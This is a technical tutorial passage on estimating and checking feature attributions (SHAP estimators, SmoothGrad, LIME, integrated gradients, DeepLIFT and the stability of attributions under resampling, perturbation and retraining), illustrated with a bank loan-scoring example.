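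A second kind of guarantee, for unbiased KernelSHAP, does not depend on γ. This variant averages suitably weighted values of v instead of solving a regression on the sample. Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *Adalina* that if |v| never exceeds a constant C, the plain version needs at most (8C² d log d / ε²) · log(2/δ) evaluations to keep ‖φ̂ − φ‖ below ε with probability 1 − δ. The version with leverage scores needs at most nine times as many, so both bounds grow as d log d / ε² for fixed C and δ.

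This follows from the bound on the variance, which is proportional to Σ 1/[q_s · s(d − s)], where q_s is the probability of drawing size s. The plain version sets q_s proportional to 1/[s(d − s)], and the leverage version makes all sizes equally likely, but both give the same sum. Setting q_s proportional to 1/√[s(d − s)], halfway between the two, minimizes the sum and removes the factor log d. This advantage depends on v being bounded. If the values of v grow in proportion to d, this choice can be worse than leverage scores by a factor of √d.

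For 30 features with C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are about 300,000 and 2.7 million evaluations. People normally use a few thousand at most and often get good estimates, because the bounds have to hold for the worst possible v. The bounds show how the number of evaluations grows as ε shrinks (halving ε quadruples it), but they are far too loose to serve as error bars. They also don't show which method is better in practice, since ordinary KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP solve the regression and usually outperform their unbiased versions.

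Li and colleagues also found that pairing reduces the average error of unbiased estimators if v never changes sign, but can increase it if v is positive for some coalitions and negative for others, as log odds often are.

### Errors on named datasets

Musco and Witter tested the estimators on tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values. On the Communities dataset, with ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error was 11.8% of ‖φ‖² for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the optimized version in the SHAP library and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Even at 1.4%, the error vector is about 12% as long as φ, enough to swap the order of features with similar values. On the Adult income dataset, the figures were 6.0%, 1.0% and 0.4%. Pairing reduced the error more than leverage scores did, cutting it by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

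Witter and colleagues found that, with 40 evaluations per feature, regression adjustment with trees had, on average over eight datasets, 3.4 times less error than Leverage SHAP, 6.5 times less than KernelSHAP and 11 times less than permutation sampling. On datasets with 30 or more features, the model they explained was itself a random forest, which favours a tree-based approximation. This can't fully explain the advantage, because on Adult they explained a neural network and the error was still 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

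The OddSHAP paper has the broadest comparison, run at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths. Outputs have different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable. DistilBERT is a language model that rates film reviews, and CG60 is synthetic. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Dataset (features) | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Regression-adjusted, trees | PolySHAP, three-way | OddSHAP |
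|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | 620 | 77 | 31 | 80 | 46 |
| Estate (15) | 5,300 | 340 | 13 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Cancer (30) | 110 | 32 | 300 | 40 | 4.2 |
| CG60 (60) | 140 | 25 | 76 | – | 6.2 |
| NHANES (79) | 3,500 | 620 | 240 | – | 58 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank of eleven estimators in its inventors' own benchmark. The order below it is unstable. Regression adjustment had nine times the error of Leverage SHAP on Cancer, but a third of its error in Witter and colleagues' test on breast cancer data. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. It proves that the leading error has the same form for weighted averages, regression adjustment and least squares, and depends only on how you sample coalitions and how well some approximation, explicit or implicit, fits v. An estimator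 that ranks high on one model can therefore rank low on another that its approximation fits badly.

### Choosing an estimator and reporting its error

Shapley values can be computed exactly for linear and tree-based models, and for any other model with up to about 15 features, since there are at most 32,768 coalitions to evaluate. With more features, the choice of estimator depends on the number of evaluations available. At around ten per feature, Leverage SHAP is a safe default, because trees fitted to so few coalitions tend to do worse than KernelSHAP. At 40 or more per feature, regression adjustment or OddSHAP is worth trying, along with a check of whether the trees predict v on held-out coalitions better than an additive fit does. If they don't, Leverage SHAP is still the safer choice.

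Repeating the whole estimate with fresh random coalitions, say ten times, gives a mean and a 95% interval to report for each feature. For ten runs, the interval is the mean ± 2.26 times the standard deviation divided by √10. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives an alternative that needs only one run. Its algorithm tracks a standard error for every feature and stops when the largest one falls below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

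Such an interval covers only the error from sampling coalitions. It does not account for the choice of value function, changes from retraining the model, or bias that all the runs share. The risk of shared bias is a reason to prefer the cross-fitted version of regression adjustment.

Suppose ten runs give average values of −0.14 for savings and −0.12 for debt, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The intervals run from about −0.16 to −0.12 for savings and from about −0.14 to −0.10 for debt. Because they overlap, the bank shouldn't tell the applicant that savings counted most. The overlap doesn't prove that the two values are equal, but the bank should report them as tied unless a larger sample separates them.

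## Attributions from gradients and local linear fits

Estimating Shapley values can take thousands of model evaluations per prediction. For neural networks, gradients take less computation. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes in one backward pass how steeply the score rises or falls with each input. Several methods turn these slopes into attributions. LIME instead fits a local linear model, using only the outputs of the model being explained.

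### Slopes and flat regions

The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the bank's formula, the gradient is 1 point per €1,000 of income, 3 for savings and −2 for debt, for every applicant. These numbers depend on the units. If the bank recorded savings in euros and income in thousands, the derivative for savings would be 0.003, and income would seem to matter far more than savings.

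Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which removes the dependence on units. For the refused applicant it gives 32, 3 and −12. These add up to 23, which is her score of 43 minus the 20 points everyone starts with. The implied baseline is an applicant whose features are all zero. Multiplying the slopes by her differences from the average applicant instead gives −2, −15 and −2, the values in her attribution table.

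A zero baseline can be a poor choice for images because, if zero stands for black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the resulting map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognized the ball.

A bigger problem is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes f(x) = min(x, 1). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 there. A decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is useless as an explanation.

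### SmoothGrad

A network's slopes can also differ sharply between images that look identical. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the slopes for one pixel while adding noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes fluctuated widely. This may be why gradient maps of photographs look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

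SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues found that setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, 5–20% and about 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues judged the settings by eye, according to which maps looked clearest, and they acknowledge that the speckles might reflect how the network really classifies.

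Sarpong and Commey show that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. This is true only if the slopes keep their signs when they are averaged. If a slope is +1 for half the copies and −1 for the rest, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 1. People often drop the signs for photographs, because an object can be lighter or darker than its background, so a SmoothGrad map is hard to interpret unless its caption says whether the signs were dropped.

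Adding noise fixes saturation only if some noisy copies of the input fall outside the flat region. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the SmoothGrad value is the probability that a noisy copy falls below 1, which is about 0.02 for σ = 0.5 and 0.16 for σ = 1.

### LIME

LIME first breaks the input into components that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then removes random sets of components, runs the model on what is left, and fits a linear model g to the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues choose g to minimize

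Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered input, and z′ is a vector of ones and zeros showing which components it still has. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly. Ω penalizes complexity. In the paper's implementation, it limits the number of nonzero coefficients to K.

For each sample, the algorithm picks how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones at random. It uses a lasso to select K components and refits their coefficients by least squares. KernelSHAP solves almost the same regression with different weights.

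LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the components it uses. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of image patches can explain why. The linear fit g can also be poor when the model is highly nonlinear near the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well g matches the model on the samples.

The LIME software treats tables differently, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. By default, it divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The linear model's inputs record only whether each value fell in the same bin as the person's own value. Each coefficient therefore compares being in the person's bin for that feature with being in the others.

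Suppose the sampled savings average €1,000, €3,000, €6,000 and €14,000 in the four bins. The refused applicant is in the lowest bin, and the other three bins average €7,667. At 3 points per €1,000, a fit without a penalty gives her savings 3 × (1 − 7.667) = −20 points. Everyone else in the lowest bin also gets −20. If one more euro moved her into the next bin, the other three would average €7,000, and her savings would get 3 × (3 − 7) = −12 points.

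The kernel width can change LIME's coefficients even when the model is linear. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) applies a version of tabular LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. Each coefficient was proportional to the slope, but the factor depended on the width and on where the input lay within its bin.

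That version weighted samples by their distance from the input. The default software instead counts how many of a sample's features fall outside the input's bins, and with those weights the kernel width has no effect on an unpenalized fit to an additive model. When the model has interactions, Garreau and von Luxburg show that a coefficient can still cancel out at certain widths. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that wider kernels give more stable coefficients but a worse local fit.

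### When a linear fit equals an average slope

Without bins, LIME is much closer to the gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a variant that adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits an unweighted, unpenalized linear model to the outputs. They prove that its expected coefficients equal the expected SmoothGrad values for the same noise. Both are

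Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy copy of the input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With one feature, this is the usual regression slope, covariance divided by variance. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which says that for normal noise this ratio equals the average derivative. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the linear fit would therefore also give 0.02 with σ = 0.5.

The number of samples that the proofs require grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for the linear fit, where d is the number of features. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples, but SmoothGrad still converged faster.

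Stein's lemma doesn't apply to models with jumps, so the equality fails for decision trees. Under the earlier rule, savings below €6,000 score 3 points and savings of €6,000 or more score 18. SmoothGrad gives zero for savings because the slope is zero on both sides of the jump. For an applicant with €1,000 and noise with a standard deviation of €3,000, the linear fit gives a slope of about 0.5 points per €1,000, because some of the noisy copies land above the jump.

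### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up the slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Take the straight line x′ + α(x − x′) and let α run from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Feature i's attribution is the integral of its own term:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

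Adding these up over all features gives the integral of the total rate of change, which equals f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so completeness holds.

For min(x, 1) with x = 2 and baseline 0, the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points 2α, with α running from 0 to 1. The function's slope is 1 until α = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its integral over α is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 between baseline and input gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output.

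Software replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points. With five points, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) and using more points if they don't. The sum can be correct even when individual attributions are wrong, because errors in different features can cancel.

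Integrated gradients often agrees with single-baseline Shapley values. If income (a) and savings (b) can take any value from 0 to 1 in the formula 0.5a + 0.3ab, both methods give 0.65 to income and 0.15 to savings for an applicant at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The methods differ for x₁²x₂ at the same point, where the Shapley values are 1/2 each and integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Shapley values are also 1/2 each, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline.

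### When integrated gradients is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues supported their method by arguing that only path methods, which integrate slopes along a path, satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike.

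Both steps turned out to have counterexamples. Those to the first step are in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). The second fails because a path can follow the straight line whenever two features share the same baseline and input values, and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the claim with different axioms:

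| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Path methods with one path that never doubles back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods, for smooth models | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All baseline methods, for smooth models | Credit in proportion to exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |

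Affine scale invariance means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves its attribution unchanged. Positivity rules out negative attributions if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. Proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one feature's slope is never steeper than another's, even when the two features belong to different models, its attribution per unit of change can't be larger.

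Completeness, linearity, positivity and the dummy axiom alone allow any average over paths along which no feature reverses direction, including single-baseline Shapley values. The additional axioms are harder to defend. Proportionality comes from sharing costs among investors, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it makes more sense there than for features of a model. All of these results also assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

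The integral must also exist, and it doesn't for max(x₁, x₂) along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function isn't differentiable anywhere on that line. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the maximum is coded. A network can compute it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the software sets ReLU's slope at zero to zero, x₂ gets all the credit. Under the same convention, the equivalent formula ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives all the credit to x₁.

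### Choosing a baseline and a path

Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. A path from (0, 0) that moves x₁ first gives the same result, because the output stays at zero until x₂ starts to move. If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets all the credit. The single-baseline Shapley values are the average of the attributions from these two paths.

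Common baselines for images include a black image, random noise, a uniform grey image and a blurred copy of the input. A black baseline often produces clean attribution maps but gives no attribution to black parts of the object. A blurred copy keeps the overall colours, so the attributions reflect the details that blurring removes. Blur Integrated Gradients also uses blurring to define the path, which passes through progressively less blurred versions of the input. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses the path based on the gradients along it, which can reduce noise but gives up symmetry.

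For tabular data, a baseline of all zeros is often unrealistic because few applicants have no income, savings or debt. The average case or a particular group, such as recently approved applicants, is a more sensible baseline. Expected gradients averages attributions over many baselines from the training data. For text, people usually use word vectors set to zero as the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The score alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. A baseline without signal is easier to construct for a photograph than for a loan file, where every value gives information about a person.

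### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the input. The basic rule splits each neuron's share, called its relevance, in proportion to what its inputs contributed. If one input added 3 to a neuron and another added 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2. Each layer's relevances add up to the same total. When the contributions nearly cancel, the rule divides by almost zero, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. In ReLU networks without bias terms, that variant is equivalent to gradient times input.

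DeepLIFT compares each neuron's value with its value under a reference input. It replaces the slope with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. For min(x, 1), moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. DeepLIFT handles saturation correctly in this example and takes about as much compute as a single gradient.

The drawback of both methods is that they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two at the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0):

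- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the network on the first line, and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The chain rule holds for derivatives but not for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT uses, so DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how a network's computation is divided into intermediate steps.

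### How much the axioms determine

With the same baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all agree on a linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this agreement to models that are nearly linear. They consider any attribution method φ that satisfies completeness for a fixed baseline x′, linearity and the dummy axiom. Pick a point x₀ and split a smooth model f into its linear approximation at x₀ and a remainder R. Linearity lets you attribute the two parts separately. The approximation is a sum of terms that each involve one feature, so the dummy axiom and completeness fix its attribution exactly. The result is

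φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. With x₀ = x and a baseline of zero, the first part is gradient times input.

For features between 0 and 1, the remainder's attributions φ(x, R) have length at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features. M is the model's greatest curvature, measured by its second derivatives, and L limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), gradient times input gives (1, 1) and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), so the remainder contributes (−1/2, −1/2), with length 0.71. The bound in this case is 2, twice the total output to be explained.

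The existence of L is an extra assumption, and integrated gradients doesn't satisfy it. The function 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.01, yet its integrated gradients on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 10 and −10. A separate argument does bound integrated gradients by M√d, because a slope can't change much from its value at x₀ unless the model curves. So on nearly linear models, these methods all still come close to gradient times input.

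The theorem is much less informative about saturation. A smooth version of min(x, 1) has a sharp bend, which makes M large and the bound loose. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by smoothing them, but M grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original.

They conclude that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and that methods satisfying them may share the faults of gradient times input, such as tending to highlight edges. This seems only partly right. The axioms are restrictive for nearly linear models, where gradient times input gives nearly correct attributions anyway. For strongly curved models, the axioms are too permissive, since they allow both (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) as attributions for min(x₁, x₂).

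Their alternative keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition, which requires that if a sequence of models converges to f, its attributions converge too. They first define attributions for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and then build other models from these. Each feature's attribution is a weighted average, or more generally an integral, of the model's outputs, with weights chosen by the user. With one choice of weights, the attribution of x₁ is the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other features vary uniformly.

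This framework includes some familiar methods, but it lacks guarantees that people may want. For example, with those weights, the attributions for the model f = x₁ at the input (1, 1) are 1 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, although the model doesn't use x₂. Taimeskhanov and Garreau offer a test for whether the weights recover the important features of a linear model, but it requires knowing those features in advance.

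### Which method to use and what to report

| Method | Access needed | Suited to | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradients | Finding which small changes would move the score | Units, noise level, number of copies, signed or absolute values |
| LIME | Outputs only | Any model, when a short list of words, patches or ranges is enough | Components or bins, distance, kernel width, samples, K, quality of fit |
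| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Dividing the difference from a meaningful baseline | Baseline, path, number of points, error in the sum |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | Every layer | Fast attributions for networks with standard layers | Rule for each layer, reference input, network architecture |

For tree models, exact Shapley values are usually better than any method in this table. For a neural network that scores loan applications, integrated gradients with the average applicant as the baseline is a reasonable default.

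Whichever method you use, you should also report which output it explains. A classifier may return log odds or a probability, and the probability saturates. At log odds of 5, the probability is 0.993 and its gradient is about 150 times smaller than that of the log odds. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the features keep their order. With integrated gradients, the order can differ between the two outputs, because using the probability gives a larger share of the attribution to features that matter early on the path, before the probability levels off.

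## Checking whether an attribution is stable

Repeating an estimate with fresh random coalitions shows how much sampling error it contains, but attributions also change for other reasons. The bank might switch to another method, choose different settings, receive slightly different figures for the applicant, or retrain its model. You can find out which of these changes matter by making them one at a time.

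| What changes | What stays fixed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Model, input, baseline, explained output | Compare the top features, their order and their signs |
| Settings | Model, input, method | Repeat with several background samples, kernel widths or noise levels |
| Input | Model, method, settings | Shift features by amounts too small to matter and see whether the order changes |
| Training | Input, method, settings | Retrain at least five times and count how often two features swap places |

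A change isn't always a fault. If a retrained model relies on different features, an accurate attribution has to change with it.

### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs.

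The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if position and sign both match. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

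For the refused applicant, the gradient is 1 for income, 3 for savings and −2 for debt, while gradient times input gives 32, 3 and −12. Ranked by absolute value, the top two features are savings and debt for the gradient, and income and debt for gradient times input, so feature agreement is 1/2. The order of all three features is exactly reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. Both attributions are still correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while gradient times input also depends on the feature's value.

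Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured seems to be of this kind. On records of criminal defendants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes. Gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, and both of these measure differences from a baseline. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

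When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) later extended the measurements to text summarization, and *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) extended them to many models of the same data, where earlier studies had used one or a few. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods a training objective. When a model is trained this way, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that its explanations are right.

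Comparing attribution methods makes more sense when they use the same baseline and explain the same output, as with integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values. If two such methods disagree, the model probably has strong interactions between features, or one of the estimates is poor.

### Different settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate the random seed used for training from the one used for the explanation. With the model fixed, they explained each prediction five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background cases each time. For a transformer trained on a credit dataset with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same person. KernelSHAP's budget covered all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features, so the differences probably came from the choice of background cases. On two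 smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

Whether these results look stable depends on the measure. Almost no pair of runs on the credit data differed by more than the researchers' reference level for random variation when measured by the distance between the two lists of attributions, but 49% did when measured by the overlap between their top three features. If the bank is going to tell people their top three reasons, it should test whether the top three stay the same between runs. It should also test cases where the model is very confident, because rankings often changed in those too.

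Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages can make the runs agree. On the credit data, however, 78–90% of the resulting explanations had top three features that differed markedly from those of a reference using the whole training set. The cluster averages define a different value function, so the attributions were stable but measured something different from the reference. A larger random background is usually better, though it takes more computation.

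For anyone choosing between methods, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) generally found more reliable rankings with SHAP than with LIME.

### Slightly different inputs

With LIME's bins, one extra euro could move the savings attribution from −20 to −12, although it changed the score by only 0.003 points.

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, test SHAP with realistic neighbours of each case. To find these neighbours, they generate counterfactuals with several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep the K nearest. They then measure how far each feature's SHAP value shifts, using the same background data and the model's log odds throughout. They also compare the shifts between groups of people, since explanations could be less stable for some groups than others.

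Attributions should shift between an input and its counterfactual. The decision is different, so the score has changed, and completeness requires the attributions to change with it. If the refused applicant had €4,000 more in savings, her savings attribution would rise from −15 to −3. Her score would gain the same 12 points, so the shift is not a sign of fragility. A stricter test would use neighbours with almost the same score. Even then, the attributions need not be perfectly smooth, because perfect smoothness can conflict with useful advice on recourse.

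### Soft stability

Some explanations list only the most important features, such as the top quarter of the patches in an image. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, test whether the model's prediction from those features alone stays the same when more are revealed. In one of their examples, a network recognized a loggerhead turtle from the patches selected by LIME, but its prediction changed to "coral reef" when three more patches were revealed.

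The stability rate τ_r is the probability that the prediction stays the same when you add a random set of at most r unselected features, with every such set equally likely. Hard stability requires that no such set changes the prediction, so τ_r = 1. Soft stability reports the rate itself, which you can estimate for any model:

1. Pick how many features to add, from 0 to r, with probability proportional to the number of sets of that size.
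2. Pick that many unselected features at random and reveal them.
3. Run the model and record whether the prediction is unchanged.
4. Repeat N times and report the fraction of unchanged predictions.

Most draws add close to r features, because there are more large sets than small ones. With 49 of 196 patches selected and r = 2, there are 147 ways to add one patch and 10,731 ways to add two, so nearly 99% of draws add two.

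To estimate τ_r to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 185 runs of the model, however many features it has. Showing that changes are rare takes fewer runs. If none of 29 draws changes the prediction, you can be 95% confident that at most 10% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

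On image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections. On a language model, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

Smoothing the model can raise the stability rate. The smoothed model averages the original model's predictions over many copies of the input, keeping each feature in a copy with probability λ. Jin and colleagues prove that if a certain lower bound on the original model's stability rate is 1 − Q/γ, the bound for the smoothed model is 1 − λQ/γ. Q depends on how strongly the features affect the output, alone and in combination, and γ is the distance to the decision boundary. With λ = 1/2, a guarantee of 80% becomes 90%. The theorem uses the same γ for both models, but smoothing can also shrink that distance, so the experiments are better evidence. They found that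 mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy. Earlier certificates of hard stability covered at most 1/(2λ) added features, so covering even two meant lowering λ to 1/4, which reduced accuracy much more.

The improved rate applies to the smoothed model, so it's only relevant if you deploy that model. A high rate also doesn't show that the explanation contains the right features, because a model that always gives the same answer has perfect soft stability for any selection of features.

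### Retraining and correlated features

When two features carry nearly the same information, a training algorithm can rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits any ranking of features by overall importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP value over many cases. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
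- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every equally good model.
- **Total:** the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose income matters more than savings in one model, and less in an equally good model. A total ranking has to put one above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. If income comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to the second model, and if savings comes first, it's unfaithful to the first. So no ranking can be total, stable and faithful.

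The proof is simple, and the result depends largely on the strict definition of stability. Most people would want the explanations of two models to differ if the models rely on different features. The result matters because banks and hospitals often treat a ranking from one model as a finding about their applicants or patients.

Equally good models are certain to disagree about which of two features matters more if swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Any model that relies more on one feature then has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other, as long as the type of model allows the swap. Random training is equally likely to produce either model, so each feature ranks first in half the retrained models.

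Real features are rarely exact duplicates. When two features differ, Caraker and colleagues approximate the flip rate, the share of retrained models that reverse the features' usual order of importance, as Φ(−Δ/σ). Here Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An average gap of half a standard deviation gives a flip rate of 31%, and a gap of two standard deviations gives 2%.

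Two measurements of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. The researchers found no unstable pairs in the Lending Club loan data. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was three times as important, so their order of importance never changed.

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. They consider 68% conservative because using only 20 models misses many borderline pairs. But one pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable, so a fairly stable dataset with hundreds of pairs can be counted by chance. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

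Individual explanations can also depend on the choice of model. In a simulation with 25 models and several correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants had a top reason that depended on which model the lender used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP values differ between types of model even when their predictions agree.

Retraining doesn't always change attributions this much. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature highest for all 27 near-optimal models on almost every input from a wine-quality dataset. SHAP varied more across the same models, so some of this agreement may come from LIME being less sensitive to differences between them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews research finding that more training data improves stability.

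### How much boosting favours one twin

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how, when two features are highly correlated, the one that happens to be chosen early keeps its advantage in later trees.

Suppose the twin features have variance 1 and correlation r. Once the early trees have used the first feature, only the part of the second that the first can't predict is still useful, and that part has variance 1 − r². If each feature's number of splits is proportional to its useful variance, and its importance is proportional to its number of splits, the first feature gets 1/(1 − r²) times the importance of the second. This ratio is about 2.8 when r = 0.8 and 10.3 when r = 0.95.

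Measured ratios were much smaller, only about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.95 for trees with a single split. Caraker and colleagues therefore correct the formula to 1/(1 − αr²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that one split captures. For a normally distributed feature, α is 2/π, or about 0.64, which lowers the predicted ratio at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.7. The corrected formula fits single-split trees well, but it is at best a rough guide for the trees people normally use, because at depth 3 the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 at every correlation they tried, and at depth 10 the formula didn't fit.

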